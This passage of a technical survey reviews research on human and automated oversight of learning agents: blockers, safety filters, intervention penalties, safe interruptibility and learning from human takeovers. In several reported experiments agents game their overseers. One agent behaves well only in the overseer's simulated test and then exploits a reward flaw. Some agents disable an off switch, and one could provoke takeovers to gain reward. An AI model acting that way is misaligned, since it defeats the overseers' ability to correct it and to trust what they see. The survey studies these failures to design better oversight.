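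In a small island world surrounded by water, the resulting blocker agreed with the human on 89 percent of test cases, compared with 78 percent for a blocker trained on a model-free agent's behaviour. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Averaged across the four training-set sizes, the two blockers caught almost the same share of bad actions, 98 and 98.5 percent, although Prakash and colleagues report that detection improved as well.

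Training was much safer with the model. The agent fell in the water 22 times with both the model and the blocker, 100 times with the model alone, 157 with the blocker alone and 188 with neither. Those 22 falls happened even though the blocker had caught every bad action in its test.

Xu and colleagues used a model to prevent catastrophes that have early causes. Before each action, their program simulates several steps of the agent's current policy and has a group of blockers score every predicted step. If the highest average score exceeds a threshold, a planner searches the model for a safer action. Because the model predicts what will happen, the human only has to recognise a collision, not foresee it.

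They tested this on a puck that must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One version of the puck could stop in a single step, while the other needed about 13 steps from full speed, so blocking it at the last moment was too late. A blocker in the style of Saunders and colleagues protected only the first puck, while the version with look-ahead brought collisions close to zero for both. Predicting further ahead than the stopping distance added little safety. Someone still has to choose how far ahead to predict for each task, and Xu and colleagues say the method is sensitive to its settings.

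Each label took only about a tenth of a second, so labelling took three to five hours per task. To get enough examples, the researchers started agents near obstacles and withheld the penalty for hitting them, so that the agents would not learn to stay away. This is harmless in simulation, but on a real machine a human would have to block every one of those attempts.

A learned model can also supply the dangerous examples. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) asked 20 people to explore a three-dimensional arena while staying away from its edge. The researchers trained a video simulator on the recordings, and a person rated simulated clips, including some that the program had chosen because it predicted very low rewards for them. Nobody had to wait for an agent to approach the edge, so the ratio ρ no longer determined how much human labour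 was needed.

The exploration took 160 hours of human time and the ratings took 10. The resulting agent planned its moves using the simulator and the ratings, without a separate blocker. In the arena with the edge, the process led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were mistakes by the human explorers.

### What has become easier since 2017

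Robotics researchers now build blockers on world models, which are networks that compress camera images into a compact code and predict how the code will change. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained one to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. A person labels only visible failures. From these labels a classifier learns a score ℓ(z), which is negative when the code z represents a failure. The program then works backwards through the model's predictions:

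V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

V(z) is the lowest score the robot will get from here on if it acts as well as it can. V is therefore negative in an irrecoverable state, even if no sweets have fallen yet. The blocker needs to act before the robot reaches such a state. In a simulated task with blocks, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

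This relaxes the 2017 requirement that an overseer be able to avert the catastrophe at the last moment. It also uses human labour more efficiently, since the labels came from 1,300 recordings rather than live oversight. With a poorly trained robot policy, the blocker reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, though the robot still spilled in about a quarter of 15 runs. The blocker also worked when a human steered the arm by remote control. But the recordings included 150 deliberate spills, and nobody could collect such data for accidents that injure people.

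Two related methods reduce the work of building a blocker for each new task. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a new catastrophe by supplying an image of the situation to avoid, whereas the 2017 blockers each learned one fixed set of catastrophes. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) builds blockers on several existing vision networks instead of training one from scratch, although its failure labels come from a simulator.

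The Road Runner problem, in which a blocker meets something unlike its training data, has proved harder. World models have a similar problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a model whose training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. The model's prediction of this event showed the car jumping to a safe place. A blocker that relies on such a prediction will let the car enter the area.

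Seo and colleagues train several networks to make the same prediction and count strong disagreement among them as a failure. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack. The arm failed in 41 percent of runs without a blocker, 30 percent with an ordinary world-model blocker and 20 percent with their blocker. Their blocker overrode the robot 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary one, and more runs ended with the task unfinished. Seo and colleagues do not guarantee zero failures, and they note that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes and making the blocker more cautious when the errors grow.

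Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) also put the choice of threshold on a firmer basis in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a method called conformal calibration. In a task where a ball is steered through a maze with a movable obstacle, they took 598 dangerous actions that the blocker had not been trained on, ranked them by score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest. A new dangerous action of the same kind then has at most a 2 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. The table shows how many safe actions the blocker refused at different limits, using either the world model's own image code or a separate one trained only to recognise danger.

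| Misses allowed | Safe actions refused, world model's code | Safe actions refused, separate code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

A strict limit therefore has much smaller drawbacks when the blocker has the right information. The world model's code left out the obstacle, even though it was visible in the images. With that code, the blocker met the 2 percent limit overall but missed 15 percent of the dangers that the obstacle caused. A weakness like this can go unnoticed in an average, and an agent rewarded for exploiting it may well find it.

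Certifying a very low miss rate also takes a lot of human labour. An upper limit of δ on the miss rate requires at least 1/δ − 1 dangerous examples not used in training, so the 120 examples from Pong could support a limit of about 0.8 percent at best. For a limit of one in 10,000, the labour formula with the Pong figures gives about 370 hours, and far more once the agent rarely attempts dangerous actions.

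The guarantee also assumes that future dangers resemble the calibration examples, which in the maze came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to actions that a planner chooses. An agent's behaviour also changes during training, as it did in Road Runner, so later dangers may not resemble the early examples. One response is to keep training the blocker as the agent learns. In *UniIntervene++*, a program decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, and it keeps learning alongside the robot's policy. A human still stands by to take over if the program fails.

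## What the agent learns from being overruled

A human or a blocker can stop a dangerous action, but the agent still learns from that step. As in the lava grid, the algorithm can credit the outcome to the proposed action or to the executed one. Suppose a drone proposes to fly straight towards a wall, the overseer turns it left, and the drone earns a reward of 1 at the next waypoint. If the algorithm credits the proposed action, the agent learns that flying towards the wall is worth 1. Crediting the executed action avoids this mistake, but the agent still learns nothing about the wall.

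### A decision process in which actions can change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out what different algorithms learn in the long run. They add one element to the usual Markov decision process, the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the agent's policy is π:

P_A(a | π, s)

With no overseer, P_A, the probability that the agent carries out action a, equals the probability that the policy gives to a. If an overseer always replaces "straight on" with "left" near a wall, then in those states "straight on" has a probability of 0, and the probability the policy gave it is added to that of "left". Langlois and Everitt call the resulting model a modified-action Markov decision process. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the model also covers an overseer who tests the agent in simulation before letting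 it act, as well as accidental changes, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

In this model, each algorithm records the executed action, but the algorithms differ in the next action, a′, that they use in the target r + γQ(s′, a′). Suppose r is 0 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the agent would fly straight, which it rates at 8, but the overseer would turn it left, which the agent rates at 5. Q-learning uses the highest-rated action, so its target is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Virtual Sarsa, a variant of SARSA, draws a′ from the agent's own policy and here also gets 7.2. Empirical Sarsa uses the action executed after any correction, here the left turn, so its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

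Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the values of the environment without an overseer, so the agent ends up acting as though nobody will change its actions. Empirical Sarsa takes later interventions into account, but chooses its current action as though the overseer won't change it. It may also never converge. In one example, the overseer replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. The action looks best until the policy becomes certain of it, and then the replacement makes it look bad.

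Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward, so they adapt to interventions in whatever way increases that total.

Earlier researchers attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still behaves like Q-learning, so the difference must come from which next action the update target uses.

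The convergence proofs for Q-learning require the agent to keep executing every action in every state. An overseer who always stops a catastrophic action breaks this condition, so Q-learning can be relied on to learn how bad a crash is only if some crashes happen.

### What the algorithms did in tests

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10 percent of the time it gets the other one. In either task, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent reaches the real task, an overseer first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task, and the agent receives −3.

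Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and it reached the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

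An agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse because it keeps trying to exploit the real task and the overseer keeps stopping it. During training, random exploration made the agent do something else in the simulation about 7 percent of the time. In those cases, the overseer let its real action through, which is how the agent could learn that exploiting the flaw was worth 3.

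Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well in the overseer's test and exploiting the flaw in the reward afterwards. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

An agent that ignores changes to its actions may also fail to avoid harmful changes, as experiments in two small grid worlds show. In the first, an overseer may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent presses a button that disables the off switch. In the second, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, but random moves then replace 90 percent of its actions. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky.

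None of these algorithms distinguishes an overseer's correction from damage to the agent. The designer can do so by choosing which actions to record. If the whisky agent records its proposed actions, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment's response and learns to avoid the whisky.

The proofs cover agents that keep a table of values, so they don't establish what actor-critic methods will do. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a simpler method that adjusts the policy directly, with a program that favoured the actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other algorithms and earned the least. The researchers left the explanation to future work.

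### When the agent counts on a rescue

An agent can also come to depend on its overseer. Suppose a drone can take a short route with a reward of 10 or a detour with a reward of 9. A thin cable hangs across the short route, and hitting it gives a reward of −100. The drone's camera can't detect the cable, but the overseer sees it and steers the drone around it every time. Because the rewards reflect the overseer's corrections, the drone learns that choosing the short route is worth 10 and prefers it. Once the overseer leaves, the drone hits the cable on every trip by that route and receives −100.

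Now suppose the overseer misses the cable on a fraction m of trips. The short route is then worth:

10(1 − m) − 100m = 10 − 110m

This is more than 9 as long as m is below 1/110, or about 0.9 percent. If the overseer misses one case in 200, the short route is worth 9.45, so the agent keeps taking it and crashes about once in 200 trips. If the overseer misses one case in 50, the short route is worth only 7.8, and the agent learns to take the detour, though only after some crashes. A more reliable overseer prevents more harm during training but gives the agent less evidence of the danger.

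An intervention penalty can correct this. If the agent loses p each time the overseer steps in and the overseer never misses, the short route is worth 10 − p, so any penalty above 1 makes the detour better. If the overseer misses one case in 220, a penalty just over 0.5 is enough. To set the penalty, the designer needs some idea of what the agent gains by relying on the human. If the short route were worth 15 and the overseer never missed, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

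A much smaller penalty could work if the drone could detect the cable. It could then keep the full 10 by steering around the cable on its own, so even a penalty of 0.1 would give it an incentive to learn to do so.

### Setting an intervention penalty

Penalties also help in practice, at least when the overseer is a program. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of automatic safety check on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Training went better when they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward each time the check intervened.

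The penalty can be the same for every intervention or depend on the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained drone controllers alongside a safety filter, a kind of shield that changes each action as little as possible. They got their best results by subtracting the squared difference between the two actions, multiplied by a weight α:

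r − α(proposed action − executed action)²

Suppose the agent's penalty is α times the square of the correction in degrees, with α set to 0.01. If the filter changes a turn of 30 degrees to 10, the agent loses 4. If it changes a turn of 12 degrees to 10, the agent loses only 0.04. This scaling makes sense for a filter that changes actions only as much as needed, because a large correction then means a very unsafe action. With human overseers, the size of a correction also partly reflects how the person steers, since a startled person may swerve much further than necessary. A fixed penalty may then be the better choice.

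An agent's dependence on an overseer is sometimes acceptable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit how well an agent can eventually perform. The filter keeps the agent within a safe set of states, so the agent's training can focus on the task. But this requires a filter that is present during both training and use and catches every unsafe action. Human overseers get tired and aren't always available, so an agent trained with one may have to act without one.

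As a side effect, a penalty lowers the agent's reward whenever a human intervenes, whether or not the intervention was justified. In the off-switch world, this would add to Empirical Sarsa's incentive to press the button.

### Using interventions as the only reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, dispense with the task reward altogether. Their agent receives −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The argument for this runs as follows:

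1. People tend to intervene when the agent's action is worse than the one they would take.
2. An intervention is therefore evidence that the agent has just acted badly, and the absence of one is evidence that it has acted acceptably.
3. An agent that minimises interventions will therefore learn to act in ways the person accepts.
4. It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so the agent can become better at the task than the person.

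Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learns to avoid interventions has a reason to stay out of such situations.

They express the first premise as a probability. The person intervenes with probability β, such as 0.95, if

Q_ref(s, person's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

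and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref stands for the person's judgement of how good an action is, which may be better than their skill at the controls. The margin δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the person is likely to react.

**Late interventions** cast doubt on the second premise. At ten steps per second, a person who takes a second to react intervenes ten steps after the mistake, so the −1 penalty goes to a step where the agent may have done nothing wrong. Bootstrapping passes the penalty back to earlier steps, and with γ = 0.99, 90 percent of it still reaches the mistake. The steps in between are penalized too, but the agent can avoid them by avoiding the mistake. Consistent delays should therefore mostly slow learning. A delay does more harm if the danger has passed by the time the person reacts, because the agent is then penalized in a harmless situation.

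Missed interventions matter little if they are rare and random. With β = 0.95, a bad action gets an average penalty of 0.95 and a good one 0.05, so the agent can still tell them apart. Blind spots are much worse. If the overseer can't see behind a building, everything the agent does there, even crashing, gets a reward of 0, the highest available. If a crash ends the episode, the agent also avoids any later penalties. A system meant to prevent crashes would presumably need a separate penalty for the crash itself.

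Needless interventions don't distort the agent's ranking of actions if they are equally likely everywhere. But if a nervous overseer takes over whenever a drone is near a wall, the drone learns to avoid walls, including those it has to fly past.

The third premise also depends on what the overseer objects to. An overseer who stops only catastrophic actions will never overrule a drone that hovers in one place, so hovering earns the highest possible reward. RLIF therefore needs overseers to intervene against unproductive behaviour too. Given the drone's two routes, it would favour the detour even if the detour were worth only 1, unless the overseer also objected to the wasted time.

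### How well RLIF worked

Luo and colleagues first compared RLIF with HG-DAgger on simulated tasks, using scripted overseers of varying skill. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which an expert takes over when necessary and the agent copies the corrections. The table shows the results with the weakest overseers. The pen scores are success rates, and the others are percentages of a strong policy's return.

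| Task | Overseer's own level | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

These overseers performed the tasks poorly but judged actions well. In the walking task, the value estimates used to decide when to intervene came from a policy that scored about 110. When they came from a policy that scored 60, the agent's score fell from 103 to 67, and when they came from one that scored 10, it fell to 34. That is still above the overseer's own score of 20, but the large improvements depended on good value estimates. The experiments therefore support the fourth premise only for people who can recognise good actions much better than they can perform them.

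The hopping agent also did fairly well with random interventions, so their timing can't explain all of its success. Luo and colleagues put 50 expert recordings in its replay buffer before training, which may account for some of it.

A person then oversaw a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 19 successes in 20. The operator intervened whenever the arm seemed to be performing poorly, so these trials give little evidence about learning from an overseer who steps in only for danger.

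Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent's return V can fall short of the best possible return V*:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V_exp is the return from the person's own actions, V_ref is the return from a policy that matches their judgement, and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those policies' actions. Suppose the best return is 100, the person's own actions would return 60, and a policy that matches their judgement would return 95. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5. The agent's return is then at most 5 + 5 = 10 below the best. The equivalent limit for DAgger, which depends only on the person's own actions, is 40 + 5 = 45.

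These are worst-case limits, so a lower one doesn't prove that RLIF always does better. The proof also assumes that β is above one half and the same in every state, which rules out blind spots. And it limits lost return but not the number of crashes, so an agent could stay within that limit and still occasionally do something catastrophic.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Sometimes an agent should learn nothing from an intervention. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, even though going out wasn't a mistake.

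An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. In one example, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can choose between a place where it earns 0.9 per step and nobody interrupts it, and a place where it earns 1 per step but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the two choices are worth 1.8 and 2. If at least half of the attempted interruptions take effect, the second is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the first, while a safely interruptible agent still chooses the second.

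Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great ability doesn't in itself make an agent resist interruption.

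The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require enough exploration. If pressing the stop button always worked, the agent might never find out what some actions do. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one of their schedules, this probability is c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. After a million steps with c = 1, about one press in 14 would still fail. That may be tolerable if a failure leaves a robot in the rain, but it is unacceptable if the next action is catastrophic.

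An agent should ignore interruptions that have nothing to do with how well it acted, such as those caused by rain or a flat battery, because penalizing them would discourage useful work. It should learn from interventions prompted by its own actions. In the drone example, both approaches favor the detour, because the short route is worth −100 without a rescuer and less than 9 with a sufficient penalty. The agent chooses wrongly only if it assumes that rescues carry no penalty and will always be available.

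In practice, an overseer will intervene for both kinds of reason, and the algorithm can't tell which applied. The overseer could mark which interventions were the agent's fault, so that only those carry a penalty. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if the cable sometimes hung clear of the short route, deleting every rescued trip would leave only the trips where it did, and the route would look harmless.

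If a robot is stopped every night at 2 a.m., it should finish or secure its work beforehand rather than resist or ignore the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution. Another problem arises when several agents learn together, because interrupting one also changes what the others experience.

### Credit for a success the human secured

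Unearned credit can also arise within a single episode. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 only when its task is complete. It pushes a block out of line, and a person takes over and completes the task 30 steps later. With γ = 0.98, bootstrapping gives the bad push a value of 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. The critic then rates the push as fairly good, and the actor learns to repeat it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove this credit. Their method, PACT, first looks for the bad steps, using a network trained on 20 successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If there is a noticeable drop in the estimate shortly before a person takes over, PACT marks the steps from that drop until progress resumes or the takeover begins.

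It then compares how the critic rates two actions at the moment of takeover, the human's and the one the agent's policy would have chosen:

A = max(Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action), 0)

The human evidently preferred their own action, so the critic is wrong if it rates the agent's action higher. When it does, PACT subtracts the difference between the two ratings, A, from the critic's target at the last marked step and progressively less at earlier ones, down to about 5 percent of A at the first. For example, if the critic rates the agent's action at 0.7 and the human's at 0.5, the last target falls by 0.2 and the first by 0.01. If the critic rates the human's action higher, PACT subtracts nothing, even if both ratings are far too high. A separate term in the actor's training moves its output towards the human's action and away from the agent's.

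Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL, a leading method for training robot arms with human takeovers, on five real tasks. PACT raised average success from 58 to 82.5 percent and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10 to 62.5 percent. On a block-insertion task, the full method succeeded 90 percent of the time after 30 minutes, compared with 60 percent without the critic correction and 80 percent without the extra actor term. Correcting the credit the critic assigns therefore seems to matter more than training the actor to copy the human's first move.

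The critic measurements are harder to interpret because the robot's returns include successes that the person secured. On the marked steps, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return the robot went on to receive in all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's critic underestimated it in all five, by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's in four of them. A critic that matched these returns exactly would count the person's work as the agent's, so a lower estimate may be closer to what the agent could achieve alone.

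PACT also depends on finding the right steps. Its progress estimate assumes that a good attempt moves steadily towards completion. A robot that correctly pulls a jammed part back out before trying again could appear to be losing progress. If a human then took over, PACT could lower the value of the action that made success possible.

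## Using human takeovers as training data

An agent learns more from a human takeover than from a blocker's veto, which shows only that the action was wrong. A takeover also gives the agent a better action, usually several in a row, in a situation it reached by itself. The earliest methods only copied these actions. Newer ones also use the action the human rejected, or let the agent improve on the correction by pursuing a reward.

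### Learning to recover from mistakes

Good demonstrators rarely go off course, so a policy that copies them has few examples of how to recover. Suppose a cloned drone policy has a 1 percent chance of a mistake on each step and stays off course for the rest of the flight after its first mistake. On a 100-step flight, it will be off course for about 37 steps on average. If it could recover within five steps, the average would be only about 5. On a 200-step flight, the first average roughly triples to 114, while the second only doubles to about 10.

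Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), introduced DAgger to supply the missing examples. According to *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the expert's and agent's policies share control while the program collects states for the expert to label, and the agent then retrains on all the examples gathered so far. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, agents used DAgger to learn a racing game from a human and Super Mario Bros. from a planning program, and it outperformed earlier imitation methods on both.

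Labelling is harder for a human than for a program, because the human has to choose actions without being fully in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the system less safe and probably makes the labels worse. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response may turn it further, making the recorded action too strong.

HG-DAgger avoids this by giving the human full control from takeover until handback. It also learns how uncertain the policy can be before its driving becomes unreliable. In simulated and real driving tests, it did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning.

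HG-DAgger does not use what the agent does between takeovers, and its training does not directly discourage the action the human rejected. The agent also cannot learn to outperform the human it copies.

### Learning values from takeovers, without a reward

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, address the first two of these problems. Their method, PVP, trains a critic without any reward from the environment:

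1. The agent acts while a human watches. The human takes over by holding down a button.
2. During a takeover, the program stores both the human's action and the agent's proposed action in a human buffer. All other steps go into a separate agent buffer.
3. The program trains the critic to rate the human's action at +1 and the rejected action at −1.
4. It also applies temporal-difference learning to the steps in both buffers. As there is no reward, the target for Q(s, a) is γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.
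5. The actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest.

The fourth step spreads the labels to states where nobody intervened. If γ is 0.99, an action that leads to a state where the human's action is worth 1 has a target of 0.99, and the action before it has a target of about 0.98. When Peng and colleagues removed this step, the success rate on a simulated driving task fell from 86 to 22 percent.

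It matters that the labels are values and not rewards. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control, and it failed to learn the task. It could earn more by behaving badly enough to keep the human in control. With γ = 0.99, provoking a 20-step takeover would earn a discounted reward of about 18. They couldn't offset this with a reward of −1 for the rejected action, because the agent never carried that action out, so the next state needed for the temporal-difference target is unknown.

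Late takeovers remain a problem because PVP doesn't account for human reaction time. Suppose the real mistake came three steps before the takeover. The −1 doesn't apply to it, and its target depends on the best next action, which leads to the human's correction. The critic could then assign the mistake a value of about 0.97. This resembles the unearned credit that PACT is designed to remove.

Peng and colleagues also made two practical choices that proved important. As the agent improves, takeovers become rare and its own steps far outnumber them in the training data. With an older method, a car sometimes failed to learn to accelerate from a standstill, even though the human had shown it several times. PVP therefore draws half of each batch from the human buffer. It also removes random noise from the agent's actions, because people found a jittery car tiring to monitor and hard to correct.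 In the driving simulator CARLA, the success rate fell from 73 to 33 percent without the balanced batches and to 20 percent with a randomised policy.

The table shows results from another simulator, MetaDrive, where a person used a keyboard to oversee a car in heavy traffic. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG that learns from a reward with no human involved. For behaviour cloning, the crashes are those of the human who recorded the demonstrations.

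| Method | Steps under human control | All training steps | Crashes during training | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 7% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |

PVP needed much less human labour than HG-DAgger and produced a far better driver. It had slightly more crashes, presumably because the agent was in control more of the time. PVP had over 95 percent fewer crashes in total than TD3, mostly because its training was shorter. Per thousand steps, PVP had 1.9 crashes, TD3 had 1.7, and the human driving alone had 1.3. TD3's average includes a long period after it had learned to drive, so its early rate was probably higher.

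These results come from each method's best saved policy, and the researchers repeated the experiments with people fewer times than the others. The gap between PVP and HG-DAgger is probably too large for either limitation to change their order. In CARLA, with about the same amount of human input, the gap was smaller, at 73 against 47 percent.

### From simulated cars to real robots

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses values derived from takeovers to train a simulated car, and it adds two penalties. A takeover penalty encourages the car to need less help, which reduces the human's workload. A disturbance penalty discourages it from disrupting the traffic behind. An overseer trying to prevent a crash may see nothing wrong with sudden braking, even though it forces every driver behind to brake too.

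The car leads a line of simulated human drivers and must handle surprises such as obstacles and vehicles that appear suddenly. Huang and colleagues report safer driving, faster learning and less disturbance than with imitation, safe reinforcement learning or conventional methods involving humans.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted PVP to real robots. They kept the value labels and the temporal-difference step, and added a behaviour cloning term that pulls the actor towards the human's actions. The robots had no reward signal and no previous training. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

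In one task, a wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 2.5 metres wide using colour and depth images. It had to avoid obstacles and people, and stop if someone stepped in front of it. The researchers compared its policy with a cloned policy trained on about the same amount of human data, running 20 trials per test.

| Test in the corridor | Behaviour cloning | Learning from takeovers |
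|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, the delivery robot and a four-legged robot learned to follow a person from about 4 metres away. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns, which had never occurred in training. The cloned policy failed on every sharp turn. Its demonstrations rarely showed the person leaving the camera's view, so it had not learned to find them again. The robot trained with takeovers had lost sight of people during its own attempts, and the human had shown it how to recover.

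HG-DAgger's real-world test was much simpler, with a car on a straight road and a few measurements of position and speed as input. But the robot experiments don't include HG-DAgger, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from correcting the robot's own mistakes and how much came from the value labels. Peng and colleagues also don't report how many collisions occurred during training on the real robots. The finished policies usually avoided people in the tests, but the delivery robot failed 2 of its 20 trials with a moving person.

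### Improving on the human with a task reward

Without a task reward, an agent has little reason to do better than its human. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combine corrections with a reward in HIL-SERL, the system that PACT later tried to improve. Training a robot arm goes like this:

1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart and then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
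2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the recordings go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The arm practises, and the operator takes over if it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and an online buffer. The agent's own steps go only into the online buffer.
5. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. The critic learns from the reward, and the actor learns from the critic.

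Storing corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the online buffer makes training use them more often. For example, the demonstration buffer might hold 3,000 steps of demonstrations and 1,000 of corrections, while the online buffer holds the same corrections and 19,000 of the agent's own steps. If training samples equally from both buffers, it uses each correction six times as often as each of the agent's own steps.

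The actor never has to copy the operator's corrections. If the operator was slow or clumsy, the agent can find a quicker way to reach the reward, and because the discount factor γ is below 1, reaching it sooner gives a higher return.

Across ten tasks that used corrections, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each. These tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling parts of a shelf and fitting a car dashboard. With the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions, HG-DAgger had an average success rate of 54 percent. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6. HIL-SERL completed tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for the imitation policies. These average times include one task trained without corrections.

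To test how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues replaced them with extra demonstrations, 200 in total. Success fell to 48 percent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100 percent for flipping an object in a pan. The first two tasks require constant small adjustments, so the arm has many chances to drift into states that the demonstrations don't cover. Flipping is mostly one practised movement, which a person could hardly correct midway.

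The share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks for which the researchers plotted it. They found that the agent improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the critic's estimates too high and can destabilise training.

HIL-SERL's results cover success and speed and give little evidence about preventing harm. A separate low-level controller kept the arm's contact with objects safe during exploration, and operators often intervened only because the arm was stuck.

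### When the human's correction is poor

PVP assumes that the human's action is always right, so a bad correction still gets a value of +1. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions damage learning. They also work out how such actions affect safety while training is under way. The average rate of bad actions that reach the environment is at most:

κ + εψ

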